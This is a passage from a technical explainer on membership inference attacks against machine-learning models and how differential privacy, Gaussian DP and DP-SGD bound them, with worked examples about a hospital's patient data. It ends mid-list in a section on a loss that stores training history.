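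Other attacks try to infer the missing facts themselves. In *Fragments to Facts*, Rosenblatt, Han and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models on medical notes and assumed that the attacker knew a few terms from one patient's note, such as "hypertension". The attacker measures the probability the model assigns to another condition, such as osteoarthritis, given the known terms. The attacker then divides this probability by the one from a model that wasn't trained on that note, since some conditions often occur together in any population.

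On one model, the attack found 9.5% of the true conditions at a false positive rate of 2%. If one in ten of the conditions an attacker tries is correct, a positive result raises the chance that a condition is correct from 10% to about 35%. The attacker would still be far from certain, but would have learned something about a diagnosis they didn't know. The attack also assumes that the patient's note was in the training data, so an attacker unsure of this should trust the result less.

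### Why a positive result is weak proof in a dispute

Sometimes a person runs a membership test to convince someone else that a model was trained on particular data. A patient might accuse a hospital of using a scan without permission, or a publisher might accuse an AI company of training on its articles. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that an ordinary membership test can't settle such a case against the developer of a large commercial model.

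The accuser has to show that the result would be unlikely if the developer hadn't used the record. The relevant error rate is

FPR = probability that a model trained without this record would give a positive result on it

Measuring this rate requires repeatedly training the model on the developer's data without the disputed record. An outsider doesn't have that data or the exact training procedure, and can rarely afford to train a large model even once. For a small classifier like the hospital's, an outsider can train reference models on data from similar patients, but the hospital can object that its data and methods were different.

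Accusers often test the one model they have on other records that they know it didn't train on. The false positive rate (FPR) they measure this way can differ from the FPR for the disputed record, which is the share of models trained without that record that the test would still flag. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, half of all possible models trained without the disputed record have a loss of 0 on it and half have a loss of 1, while every other non-member always has a loss of 1. A test that flags losses below 0.5 never flags the other non-members, so its FPR appears to be zero, but its FPR for the disputed record is 50%.

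The comparison records can also differ from the disputed one, as they do when researchers use articles published after the model's training data was collected. Choosing disputed articles from just before that date and comparison articles from just after it reduces the difference, but the developer may have collected that source much earlier, in which case none of the disputed articles would be in the training data.

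Using an author's unpublished drafts for comparison creates a subtler problem. Suppose J.K. Rowling had picked Harry Potter's name at random from a list that also included "Leo Osborne". A model trained on none of the books would still assign a higher probability to the published text than to a version about Leo Osborne, because publication led to reviews, fan sites and encyclopedia articles about Harry Potter, and the model would have been trained on those.

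Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that attacks often flag non-members that closely resemble a member. A developer accused of training on a particular record could show a judge these errors and argue that the model had trained on a similar record instead.

### Evidence that holds up better

Zhang and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that avoid the need to retrain the model. The clearest is a planted random string, or canary. Before publishing an article, its owner picks a string at random from a large set and hides it in the page's code. Later, they compute the model's loss on every string in the set and rank the results from lowest to highest. If the model never trained on the planted string, its training was independent of the owner's choice, so

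FPR ≤ k / N

where N is the number of possible strings and the owner claims a match only if the planted one is among the k lowest. With 1,000 possible strings, a planted string that ranks first gives an FPR of at most 0.1%. The guarantee fails if other people copy the string or if it influences what they write. It also can't help someone who planted nothing before the developer collected the data.

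A watermark works similarly. It uses a secret random key to favour certain words throughout a text, and models trained on the text pick up traces of this preference. Zhang and colleagues cite a result in which the traces were detectable when 5% of the training text was watermarked. Most owners could supply only a far smaller share of a commercial model's training text.

Owners can also try to make the model reproduce a long, distinctive passage from a short prompt, since a match would be very unlikely by chance. This doesn't work on the hospital's classifier, which outputs only diagnosis probabilities. Hallinan and colleagues point out that such evidence covers only the training texts that a model can reproduce closely.

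Later work suggests that testing many documents together is more promising. Banaei and colleagues could rarely identify a single document, but they estimated that 13 matched pairs, each with one training document and one held-out document, would give an 80% chance of detecting the training at a 5% false positive rate. They needed 87 pairs when they used the public checkpoint from before the final training stage as their reference. Turning the model into a chat assistant left 89% of the average effect intact.

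Testing more documents doesn't fix a bad comparison, however. Banaei and colleagues compared sets of 13 research papers that were not in the model's training data with posts from question-and-answer sites, and the test wrongly identified the papers as training data more than 99.9% of the time. They had an open model, a close reference and pairs of documents from which one was held out at random. Someone suing the developer of a closed model would usually have none of these.

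## Why does differential privacy limit every such attack?

Membership inference works because the hospital would probably have published a detectably different model if it had left the patient out. Differential privacy limits this difference, so it limits every attack that relies on it.

### The definition

Training is partly random, so A(D), the model that a training procedure A produces from a dataset D, can differ from run to run. Two datasets are *neighbouring* if they differ in one record, such as the hospital's 10,000 patients and the same group without the target patient. The procedure is *(ε, δ)-differentially private* if

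P[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible models.

The parameter ε limits how many times more likely any outcome can become when one record changes, and δ allows a small additional difference in probability. With δ = 0, the limit is a factor of 1.1 at ε = 0.1, 2.7 at ε = 1 and almost 3,000 at ε = 8. The limit applies in both directions because either dataset can be D. Trainers usually meet it by capping each record's contribution to training and adding random noise.

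Papers define neighbouring datasets differently. Modi and colleagues add or remove one record, while *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Dong, Roth and Su, 2019) defines neighbours by replacing one record, which keeps the dataset the same size. A replacement is a removal plus an addition, so when δ = 0, a procedure that satisfies the add-or-remove version at ε = 1 satisfies the replacement version at ε = 2 or less. The derivations below work for either version, but values of ε from different papers may not be comparable.

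Dong and colleagues stress that the definition holds the datasets fixed and that its probabilities come only from the randomness of the procedure. Differential privacy is therefore a property of how the hospital trains the model. Nobody can confirm it by inspecting the weights, because a procedure with no privacy could have produced the same ones. The randomness also has to stay secret. An attacker who knew the other records and the random seed could rerun the training with and without the target patient and see which result matched the published file.

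### From the definition to the error rates

However complicated an attack on a given record is, it outputs "member" for some models and "non-member" for the rest. *Bounding Membership Inference* (Thudi, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) therefore represents the attack as the set S of models for which it outputs "member". For LiRA, S contains every model that gives the patient's true diagnosis a high enough probability.

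Let D_in be the dataset with the target patient and D_out the one without. Then

TPR = P[A(D_in) ∈ S] and FPR = P[A(D_out) ∈ S]

and the definition immediately gives

TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ

The models outside S also form a set, so the definition applies to them too. Taking D_out first gives 1 − FPR ≤ e^ε · (1 − TPR) + δ, which rearranges to

TPR ≤ 1 − e^(−ε) · (1 − δ − FPR)

The limit TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ matters most when false positives are rare, and the corresponding limit 1 − FPR ≤ e^ε · (1 − TPR) + δ matters most when the attack finds nearly all members. Both still hold if the attacker chooses partly at random, because the attack's TPR and FPR are then averages over several sets S.

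When δ is 10⁻⁵, differential privacy with ε below 3.9 rules out any attack that finds 5% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%. At ε = 1, an attack with that false positive rate can find at most 0.27% of members.

The TPR is the share of repeated training runs with the patient's data in which the attacker says the patient was included, and the FPR is the same share for runs without that data. Once the hospital has published one model, the attacker's answer about it is either right or wrong, and a lucky guess doesn't contradict the theorem.

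### Anything the attacker computes

Attackers rarely use the raw weights θ. They compute something from them, such as a loss, a gradient or the answers to a million queries. Call the result g(θ), and suppose the attacker says "member" whenever g(θ) falls in some set T. The models for which this happens are themselves a set of models, S = {θ : g(θ) ∈ T}, so

P[g(A(D_in)) ∈ T] = P[A(D_in) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[A(D_out) ∈ S] + δ = e^ε · P[g(A(D_out)) ∈ T] + δ

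The computation may also use its own randomness, such as when the attacker trains reference models. If that randomness is independent of the hospital's, the inequality holds for each possible outcome of it, and therefore on average. This means that no computation on the output can weaken the guarantee, which is called the *post-processing property*.

The proof makes no assumption about what g is or how long it takes to compute. The limit therefore applies to attacks that only query the model, attacks that use its gradients or activations, attacks that need unlimited computing power, and attacks nobody has invented yet. An attacker who has the weights may still learn more than one who sees only the model's answers, but the same limit applies to both.

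The proof also holds if the attacker knows the other 9,999 records, because the definition covers every pair of neighbouring datasets and the attacker can choose S to suit the pair. *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (2025) points out that this also covers an attacker who has planted some of those records.

An attacker who doesn't know the other records has to use one set S for every group of patients the hospital might have had. The attacker's TPR and FPR are averages over those groups. The inequality holds for each group and therefore for the averages, as long as the target's presence doesn't change who else is likely to be in the data. *Investigating Membership Inference Attacks under Data Dependencies* (Humphries, Rafuse and colleagues, 2020) shows that attacks can exceed the limit when records are related.

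### Caps on advantage and belief

Humphries and colleagues also derive the best general limit on the membership advantage, TPR − FPR. They write the two inequalities in terms of errors:

(1 − TPR) + e^ε · FPR ≥ 1 − δ

FPR + e^ε · (1 − TPR) ≥ 1 − δ

Adding them gives (1 + e^ε) · (1 − TPR + FPR) ≥ 2(1 − δ), and therefore

TPR − FPR ≤ (e^ε − 1 + 2δ) / (e^ε + 1)

Earlier limits were looser. Yeom and colleagues proved a limit of e^ε − 1, which exceeds 1 when ε is above 0.69 and so rules nothing out. *That which we call private* (2019) improved this to 1 − e^(−ε) · (1 − δ). At ε = 1, the 2019 limit is 0.63, compared with 0.46 for the newer formula.

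No formula that uses ε alone can give a tighter limit. *Provable Membership Inference Privacy* (Izzo, Yoon and colleagues, 2022) shows this for δ = 0 with a dataset that holds a single 0 or 1. The procedure publishes the true value with probability 1/(1 + e^(−ε)) and the wrong one otherwise, which satisfies ε-differential privacy. An attacker who trusts the output will be correct with that same probability, the highest the theory permits. This accuracy is 73% at ε = 1, and *SoK* (2026) notes that it reaches 90% at ε ≈ 2.2.

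When δ = 0, there is also a limit on what the attacker can come to believe. A positive result multiplies the odds of membership by TPR/FPR, which is now at most e^ε, so

odds after seeing the model ≤ e^ε × odds before

This bound holds even for an attacker who uses every detail of the file, because S can be as small as a narrow region around the published weights. Thudi and colleagues prove it for any starting belief by pairing each possible training set that contains the target with the same set without the target. Seeing the model also can't lower the odds by more than a factor of e^ε.

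| ε (with δ = 0) | Highest TPR at 0.1% FPR | Highest TPR − FPR | Highest belief, starting from 10% | Highest belief, starting from 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 0.05 | 11% | 0.11% |
| 1 | 0.27% | 0.46 | 23% | 0.27% |
| 2 | 0.74% | 0.76 | 45% | 0.73% |
| 4 | 5.5% | 0.96 | 86% | 5.2% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 0.999 | 99.7% | 75% |

At ε = 1, an outsider who thinks there is a 10% chance that the patient is in the data can raise that estimate to at most 23%. At ε = 8, the same outsider could become 99.7% sure, so the guarantee alone gives the patient almost no protection.

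Thudi and colleagues suggest that a trainer who has more data than needed can lower the attacker's starting belief by training on a secret random sample. If each patient has a 1% chance of being selected, then at ε = 2 the attacker's belief can't exceed 6.9%. The hospital has to leave most of its data unused, and the extra protection disappears if the list of selected patients leaks.

### What δ lets through

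The cap on belief fails when δ is above zero, and how much this matters depends on the procedure. Thudi and colleagues give an example of a one-parameter model trained for a single step with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵. The target record lowers the parameter by 1, and the trainer adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of about 4. The evidence of membership grows without limit as the published value falls further below its usual range.

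Such values are rare, though. If the target is a member, the odds rise by more than a factor of e in about one training run in 22,000, and tenfold in fewer than one in 10¹⁹.

Other procedures with the same δ can fail much worse. A procedure that publishes each patient's complete record with probability δ, and otherwise publishes nothing, satisfies the definition with ε = 0. With 10,000 patients and δ = 10⁻⁵, about one release in ten would expose somebody's whole record. For this reason, trainers usually set δ below 1 divided by the number of records, preferably far below.

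Thudi and colleagues repair the cap on belief by taking into account how often the attack says "member". Their result is equivalent to

odds after a positive result ≤ e^ε × TPR/(TPR − δ) × odds before

for any attack whose TPR is above δ. If the attack finds 1% of members and δ is 10⁻⁵, the correction raises the cap by only 0.1%. An attack can therefore beat the original cap by a wide margin only if it hardly ever flags a member.

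### The trade-off curve

The same pair (ε, δ) can describe both harmless Gaussian noise and a procedure that occasionally publishes somebody's record. *Renyi Differential Privacy* (2017) criticizes using such pairs to describe Gaussian noise because they always allow for a complete loss of privacy, even though the noise itself may rule that out.

The *trade-off curve* gives a fuller description. For each false positive rate, it shows the lowest false negative rate (1 − TPR) that any attack can reach. If all anyone knows is one pair, the best available curve is

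lowest FNR = max{0, 1 − δ − e^ε · FPR, e^(−ε) · (1 − δ − FPR)}

which just restates the two inequalities. A real procedure usually satisfies many pairs at once, with a smaller ε for each larger δ. Together they rule out attacks that any one of them would allow.

Dong and colleagues propose a family of curves with a single parameter, μ. Imagine that the attacker sees one number, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. Its mean is 0 if the patient was absent and μ if the patient was present. A procedure satisfies *μ-Gaussian differential privacy* if detecting the patient from the trained model is always at least as hard as this. The limit on attacks is then

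TPR ≤ Φ(μ − z)

where z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability FPR, and Φ(x) is the chance that it falls below x. With μ = 1 and an FPR of 0.1%, the TPR is at most Φ(1 − 3.09), or 1.8%.

LiRA's fitted curves have the same form. For the patient with the unusual scan, they were 3 standard deviations apart, which gave a TPR of 46% at the same FPR. If the hospital's training procedure satisfied the guarantee with μ = 1, no quantity computed from the model could separate the two cases that well. Dong and colleagues consider μ = 0.5 reasonably private, μ = 1 borderline and μ = 3 basically not private.

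The parameter is easy to calculate when the hospital publishes a single number with normal noise:

μ = largest change that one record can cause / standard deviation of the noise

Suppose the hospital caps each of its 10,000 patients' cholesterol values at 10 mmol/L and publishes the average. Replacing one patient changes the average by at most 0.001 mmol/L, so adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 mmol/L gives μ = 1.

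Dong and colleagues also give the exact conversion to pairs:

δ = Φ(−ε/μ + μ/2) − e^ε · Φ(−ε/μ − μ/2)

For μ = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, this gives ε ≈ 4.4. Someone who knew only that pair would have to allow for a TPR of about 8% at an FPR of 0.1%, more than four times the true limit. The difference grows quickly with ε:

| μ | Equivalent ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ | Highest TPR at 0.1% FPR, from the pair | Highest TPR at 0.1% FPR, from the curve |
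|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2.0 | 0.74% | 0.48% |
| 1.00 | 4.4 | 8% | 1.8% |
| 1.31 | 6.0 | 40% | 3.8% |
| 2.00 | 10.0 | over 99.9% | 14% |

*Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues, 2025) found an equally large difference for a real training procedure, which produced a CIFAR-10 image classifier with 81% accuracy at ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁵. Judging from the pair alone, an attack with an FPR of 10% could find more than 99.9% of members. The procedure's full curve, which almost coincides with the Gaussian one for μ = 1.57, limits this to 61%. At an FPR of 0.1%, the Gaussian limit is 6.4%. For this kind of training, an ε of 8 therefore protects members better than the pair alone guarantees, even against an attacker who knows all the other records.

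Gomez and colleagues recommend that researchers report μ, partly because values of ε are comparable only at the same δ. For example, Gaussian noise with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹ is slightly more private than Gaussian noise with ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵. But researchers can't derive μ for a procedure if all they have proved about it is a single pair of ε and δ, with δ above zero. *Closed-Form Bounds for DP-SGD against Record-level Inference* (Cherubin, 2024) derives limits on membership inference directly from the noisy training steps, without using ε and δ.

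The same curve also limits other attacks. According to *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*, if the FPR is set to an attacker's chance of success without the model, the highest TPR at that FPR is the upper limit on their chance with it. Suppose an attacker who knows the other records has a 1% chance of correctly guessing a missing value in the patient's record. With μ = 1, seeing the model can raise that chance to 9.2% at most.

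### Why ordinary attacks can fail at large ε

The trade-off curve only partly explains why ordinary attacks often do poorly against models trained with ε of 8 or more. Modi and colleagues define the true ε of a procedure as the highest value that any neighbouring datasets and any set S could produce. One strange dataset can therefore determine ε, even if the hospital's own data look nothing like it. The definition also assumes that the attacker knows every record except the target.

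The cholesterol example shows how much this knowledge can matter. Suppose the hospital uses a tenth as much noise, with a standard deviation of 0.0001, so μ = 10. In the population, cholesterol has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, and the target patient's value is 10.

- **An attacker who knows the other 9,999 values** wants to know whether the last place went to the target or to someone with a value of 5. The answer changes the average by 0.0005, which is five times the standard deviation of the noise. At an FPR of 0.1%, this attacker has a TPR of 97%.
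- **An attacker who knows only the population** has a harder problem. The average varies by about 0.01 from one random group of 10,000 people to another, so the target's effect is only 0.05 standard deviations. At the same FPR, this attacker has a TPR of 0.12%, barely better than guessing.

The hospital published the same number in both cases. The second attacker failed because the other patients' unknown values acted as extra noise, which the hospital did not have to add.

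This protection weakens as the hospital publishes more. Suppose it released averages for 250,000 unrelated measurements, and the target was one standard deviation from the mean on each. Each average would separate the two cases by 0.01 standard deviations, but all of them together would separate the cases by 0.01 × √250,000 = 5 standard deviations. The uncertain attacker would then do as well as the informed attacker did with one average. Homer and colleagues identified people in pooled DNA in a similar way. A large network has more than enough parameters to carry that many small signals.

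In *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference*, Lowy, Li and colleagues (2024) define a formal guarantee that accounts for this uncertainty, called *practical membership privacy*. Their attacker knows who is in a pool of people and that the trainer used a random half of them, but not which half. To define the guarantee, they average the probability of any given result over all the halves that contain the target, do the same for the halves that don't, and apply the usual inequality to the two averages. Every ε-differentially private procedure satisfies this guarantee with the same ε or a smaller one, but some procedures satisfy it without being differentially private for any finite ε.

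Lowy and colleagues calculated how much smaller ε becomes for the *exponential mechanism*, which picks one option from a list at random and favours those with a low loss. In one simulation, the worst-case ε was 28.5. Considering only datasets drawn from the actual pool reduced it to 5, and adding the attacker's uncertainty reduced it to 2.14. An ε of 2.14 would still allow an attacker to be right 89% of the time when half the candidates are members.

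The attacker's uncertainty mattered more when the pool contained two extreme outliers, where it lowered ε from 10 to 0.12 and so limited the attack's accuracy to 53%. An attacker who knows whether the other outlier was in the data can easily detect the target outlier, but without that knowledge may confuse the two.

These calculations explain how a large ε can coexist with weak attacks, but they don't show that a large ε protects the hospital's patients. The exponential-mechanism simulations used training sets of only six records, because the computing time grows exponentially with the number of records. Lowy and colleagues didn't study neural networks, but they also studied averages of 100 records with Gaussian noise. For those averages, the advantage of uncertainty shrank as the number of published values rose, as it does in the cholesterol example.

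### Guarantees for membership alone

Some researchers have proposed replacing differential privacy with a weaker guarantee that concerns only membership. Izzo and colleagues' version, *membership inference privacy*, also has the trainer use a random half of a pool, and requires that no attacker can guess any person's membership with accuracy above ½ + η. Differential privacy with δ = 0 guarantees this with η = 1/(1 + e^(−ε)) − ½, but a procedure can also achieve it in other ways.

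The approach of Izzo and colleagues can need less noise than differential privacy. Differential privacy needs enough noise to hide the largest change that one record could cause, while their approach scales the noise to how much the output typically varies between random halves of the data. They construct an example in which the largest possible change grows exponentially with the size of the dataset while the typical variation stays constant.

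The noise required is still large. In the simplest version of their method, limiting the attack's accuracy to 60% takes noise on a scale about 3,800 times the typical variation. They tested the method by fitting a simple three-dimensional distribution to 500,000 records. It had less error than differentially private training over most of the range, but its error fell below 100% only when the limit on the attack's accuracy was about 70% or higher. The error of the differentially private version never fell below 100%, probably because of how they ran it. With that many records, adding noise directly to the averages would have added little error.

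More seriously, an accuracy limit can permit obvious violations of privacy. Izzo and colleagues acknowledge that a procedure can satisfy their definition while occasionally publishing raw records, and they suggest checking the output for such leaks before releasing it. Suppose a procedure publishes each training patient's full record with probability 2%. An attacker's accuracy on any given patient is then only about 51%, yet a hospital with 10,000 training patients would publish around 200 complete records. *Gaussian Membership Inference Privacy* (2023) instead defines its guarantee with a trade-off curve, which limits the true positive rate at low false positive rates as well as the average accuracy.

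Lowy and colleagues found a different flaw in *distributional differential privacy*, an earlier definition for uncertain attackers. A release meets this definition if someone without the target's record could have produced something similar from everyone else's. If the total of all the records is fixed and known, that person can work out the missing record by subtraction, so the definition permits publishing the entire dataset. Practical membership privacy avoids this flaw, but Lowy and colleagues don't recommend replacing differential privacy with it. An attacker's uncertainty shrinks with each new release, so the guarantees for separate releases don't combine as they do under differential privacy.

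Researchers still disagree about how to interpret a large ε. *How to Get Actual Privacy and Utility from Privacy Models* (2025) argues that such a weak guarantee doesn't protect anyone by itself, so the trainer has to test the result. *A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds* (2025) agrees that a guarantee that is worthless in the worst case may still stop realistic attacks, but warns that published tests offer only modest guidance unless they closely match the trainer's situation.

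The argument for assuming a worst-case attacker is strongest when a release is permanent. *Balancing the privacy-utility trade-off* (2026) points out that side information may become widely available later and make a past release unsafe. If the hospital relies on outsiders not knowing who its other patients are, a leaked admissions list could remove that protection years after thousands of people have downloaded the model.

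## How is a model trained to meet the guarantee, and does hiding the intermediate models add protection?

The usual way to train a neural network with this guarantee is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (*DP-SGD*). It is ordinary batch training, except that the trainer limits how much any one record can contribute to each update and adds random noise to every update. The standard calculation of its privacy assumes that the attacker sees every intermediate model. The hospital publishes only the last one, so its patients might be safer than the calculation implies.

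### One step of DP-SGD

Each step goes as follows.

1. The trainer draws a random batch, for example by including each of the 10,000 patients with probability q = 0.01.
2. They compute the loss gradient for each patient in the batch separately and *clip* it. Any gradient longer than a fixed length C shrinks to length C and keeps its direction.
3. They add up the clipped gradients.
4. They add an independent, normally distributed random number to every entry of the sum. Its standard deviation is σC, where σ is the *noise multiplier*.
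5. They divide by the intended batch size B, multiply by the learning rate η, and move the parameters by the result.

As a formula, the step is

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − (η/B) · (Σ clip(∇ℓ(θₜ; x, y)) + σC · Zₜ)

where Zₜ is a list of standard normal numbers, one for each parameter.

With C = 1, clipping shrinks a gradient of length 5 to length 1 and leaves one of length 0.3 unchanged. Adding or removing one patient therefore changes the sum by at most C, whatever their record contains. The noise is equally strong in every direction, so an attacker who knows everything else about the step only needs to measure the noisy sum along the direction of the patient's gradient. The patient shifts the sum by at most C in that direction, and the noise there has standard deviation σC, so the step satisfies Gaussian differential privacy with μ = 1/σ. Replacing one patient with another can change the sum by up to 2C,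 which doubles μ.

### Adding up the steps

Each step gives the attacker another noisy look at the patient's gradient. Suppose the attacker sees every intermediate model and knows which k steps used the record. They can work out each noisy sum from two consecutive models, subtract the other patients' gradients and add up what remains. The k shifts add up to at most kC, while the independent noise adds up to only √k · σC, so

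μ = √k / σ

Adding up privacy losses in this way is called *composition*. It works even though each step depends on the one before, because the limit on each step's loss holds whatever model the step starts from.

Keeping the batches secret lowers the total a great deal. The attacker then knows only that each step used the record with probability q, and the likelihood ratio for one step becomes

Λₜ = 1 − q + q · p₁(v)/p₀(v)

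where v is the noisy value they observe, and p₁ and p₀ are its probability densities with and without the record. If the record is absent, Λₜ varies around 1 with variance q²(e^(1/σ²) − 1). Over many steps with a small q, the total is close to Gaussian, with

μ ≈ q · √(T · (e^(1/σ²) − 1))

The hospital takes T = 5,000 steps, about 50 of which use any given patient's record. With σ = 1, μ is 7.1 if the attacker knows which 50, and about 0.93 if they don't. A μ of 7.1 offers practically no protection, and 0.93 is just below the value that Dong and colleagues consider borderline. The approximation slightly overstates the protection, so trainers use programs called *privacy accountants* to compute the total privacy loss numerically. The lower μ also depends on the software actually drawing its batches at random.

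Many accountants, and most of the theory about hidden steps, use the *Rényi divergence*

D_α = (1/(α − 1)) · log E[Λ^α]

where α is a number above 1 and E is the average over models trained without the record. Likelihood ratios from successive steps multiply, so their Rényi divergences add. For Gaussian noise D_α is αμ²/2, and adding up k equal steps again gives μ = √k/σ. Converting the total to ε and δ loses some precision, so accountants that track the whole trade-off curve usually report a smaller ε. Bok (2026), in *Can Rényi Accountants Beat Lossless Accountants for DP-SGD?*, found exceptions when batches have a fixed size and neighbouring datasets differ by a replacement. There the trade-off curve has to combine two different worst cases, while a Rényi accountant needs only one.

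### What the noise costs in accuracy

In a network with a million parameters, noise with σ = 1 has a length of about 1,000C, while the sum of 100 clipped gradients has a length of at most 100C. Training still works because the gradients tend to point in similar directions from step to step, while the noise partly cancels out. But private training lowers accuracy. Ordinary training on CIFAR-10 commonly exceeds 95% accuracy, while the classifier that Gomez and colleagues analysed at ε = 8 reached 81%, which is about four times the error rate.

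Theory suggests that the cost depends mainly on the number of parameters and the number of records. For convex losses, which have a single valley, Watkins and Arora (2026), in *Differential Privacy of Gradient Descent on Perturbed Objectives*, cite a best achievable excess error that grows like

1/√n + √d/(εn)

for n records and d parameters. The first term is the ordinary cost of learning from a limited sample. With 10,000 patients and ε = 1, and ignoring constants, it is 0.01. The second term, the price of privacy, is 0.001 for a model with 100 parameters and 0.1 for a model with a million. Neural networks don't have convex losses, so this is only a rough guide to them.

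Ertan and van Dijk (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*, studied how much noise is needed against an attacker who sees every update during a single pass through shuffled data, split into M batches. Unless σ is at least 1/√(2 ln M), that attacker can do much better than guessing. For M = 100 the threshold is 0.33, and below it some attack misses at most 28% of members while wrongly flagging at most 28% of non-members. With a million batches, the threshold is still 0.19. Noise at these levels substantially reduced accuracy in their experiments, and the hospital, with fifty passes, would need more noise for the same protection. Ertan and van Dijk attribute the limitation to the assumption of a worst-case attacker rather than to DP-SGD itself. If a proof could account for the real attacker seeing only the final model, the hospital might be able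 to add less noise.

### Hiding the steps of a one-parameter model

The possible gain is easiest to calculate for a one-parameter model whose gradient for each record stays constant during training. In this example, C = 1, σ = 10, and training takes T = 100 steps. The calculation omits the learning rate and batch size, which only rescale the result. The attacker knows the other records and which steps used the target record.

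If all 100 steps use the target record, an attacker who sees every step has μ = √100/10 = 1. For an attacker who sees only the final parameter, the 100 shifts of 1 add up to 100 and the noise has a standard deviation of 10 × √100 = 100, so μ is also 1. The two values match because the best way to use the 100 noisy updates is to add them up, and the final parameter already gives their sum.

Now suppose only the first step uses the record. An attacker who sees the steps can look at the first update alone, where the shift is 1 and the noise is 10, so μ = 0.1. In the final parameter, the shift is still 1 but the noise from all 100 steps has accumulated, so μ = 0.01.

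If k of the T steps use the record, μ is √k/σ when the steps are visible and k/(σ√T) when they are hidden. Hiding them multiplies μ by √(k/T). For a patient whose record enters 50 of the hospital's 5,000 steps, that would be a tenfold reduction, but secret batches already provide most of it. With constant gradients and σ = 1, the values of μ are:

| What the attacker sees | Knows which steps used the record | Doesn't know |
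|---|---|---|
| Every step | 7.1 | 0.93 |
| Only the final parameter | 0.71 | 0.71 |

When the batches are secret, hiding the intermediate models lowers the highest possible true positive rate at a false positive rate of 0.1% from 1.5% to 0.9%. The gain is larger when σ is small, because keeping the batches secret then helps less.

### Why convex training forgets

Real gradients depend on the current parameters. If the target record changes the parameters slightly at the first step, every later gradient also changes a little, including those computed on other patients' records. The later steps might shrink this initial change, preserve it or magnify it.

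Feldman, Mironov and colleagues (2018), in *Privacy Amplification by Iteration*, proved that hiding the steps helps if no later step can magnify the nudge. Imagine two training runs that are a distance s apart and use the same data from then on. Each step applies the same *contractive* map to both, meaning one that never moves two points further apart, and then adds noise with standard deviation ν to every parameter. After T steps,

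D_α ≤ α · s² / (2Tν²)

which is the value for Gaussian noise with μ = s/(ν√T).

The proof divides the distance s equally among the T steps. The noise at each step hides a distance of s/T and contributes α(s/T)²/(2ν²), and the T contributions add up to the bound. Because the maps are contractive, the remaining distance doesn't grow between steps. The worst case is a map that leaves distances unchanged, as in the one-parameter model. With s = 1, ν = 10 and T = 100, the formula gives the same μ of 0.01.

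A gradient step is contractive if the loss is convex and M-smooth and the learning rate η is at most 2/M. A loss is *convex* if averaging two models' parameters never gives a higher loss than the average of their two losses. It is *M-smooth* if the gradients at two models differ by at most M times the distance between the models. In a valley with loss Mθ²/2, a step multiplies the distance between two models by |1 − ηM|, which is at most 1 for these learning rates. On a hilltop with loss −Mθ²/2, which is not convex, a step multiplies the distance by 1 + ηM, so a tiny difference between two runs can send them into different valleys.

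This kind of forgetting protects some patients more than others. In a single pass over n records, one at a time, the first patient's Rényi divergence is only 1/n of the last patient's, because the noise added at every later step also helps hide the first patient's record. The published ε has to cover the last patient too, so it doesn't improve. Feldman and colleagues suggest finishing the training on public records that need no protection. The hospital could train on its own patients' records first and a public collection of scans last, and it wouldn't have to keep the order secret.

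### When longer training stops costing privacy

Under composition, μ grows with the square root of the number of steps and never stops. Altschuler and Talwar (2022), in *Privacy of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent*, proved that for convex losses it does stop if the parameters have to stay in a bounded region. Whenever a step takes the parameters outside the region, the trainer moves them back to the nearest point inside, which is called *projection*. If D is the diameter of the region and C is a length that no gradient exceeds even without clipping, the Rényi divergence of the final model is at most a constant times

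α · (q²/σ²) · min(T, T̄), with T̄ = Dn/(Cη)

The proof counts privacy loss only over the last T̄ steps. By the time those steps begin, the runs with and without the target record may have drifted apart, but by no more than D. Noise in the last T̄ steps masks that distance, and by Feldman and colleagues' result, the privacy loss due to the distance falls as T̄ grows. Those steps also use the target record, which adds a privacy loss that rises with T̄. The two losses balance at T̄ = Dn/(Cη). This is also roughly the number of steps the runs need to drift a distance D apart, since the target record moves the parameters by at most ηC/n per step on average.

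For the hospital, with D = 10, C = 1 and η = 0.1, T̄ is a million steps, but training takes only 5,000. Altschuler and Talwar also proved that their bound is tight up to a constant factor for a wide range of settings, so before T̄, no theorem for convex losses in general can improve on composition by more than a constant factor. T̄ is much smaller if the loss is *strongly* convex, meaning that it curves upwards by at least some amount m in every direction. It is then about 1/(ηm), ignoring logarithmic factors, or 1,000 steps for m = 0.01. Adding a penalty on large parameters can make a convex loss strongly convex.

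Neural networks fail the theorem's conditions in different ways:

| Condition | Purpose in the proof | Problem with neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Convex loss | Keeps a step from driving two runs apart | Swapping two hidden units leaves a network's answers unchanged, but averaging the two versions usually gives a worse network |
| Smooth loss, with η ≤ 2/M | Keeps a step from overshooting the valley | Many networks use units that switch on abruptly, so the gradient can jump |
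| Gradients of limited length | Limits one record's effect on a step | The gradients have no fixed limit, and clipping them can destroy convexity |
| Bounded region | Limits how far apart two runs can drift | Ordinary training has no such region |

A trainer can add projection and run the algorithm on a smoothed version of the loss, but the main obstacle is the requirement that the loss be convex. Altschuler and Talwar point out that a non-convex loss can have several valleys, and that models on either side of a ridge between them move apart, so the argument fails there.

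### A loss that stores the whole history

No theorem can remove these conditions altogether. *It's Our Loss* (Annamalai, 2024) constructs a non-convex loss for which the final model reveals as much as all the intermediate models together. The model has one parameter, whose last digits hold the latest noisy value v, while the digits from the tens upwards hold a running total of the evidence for membership.

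1. They separate the parameter into the running total and v.
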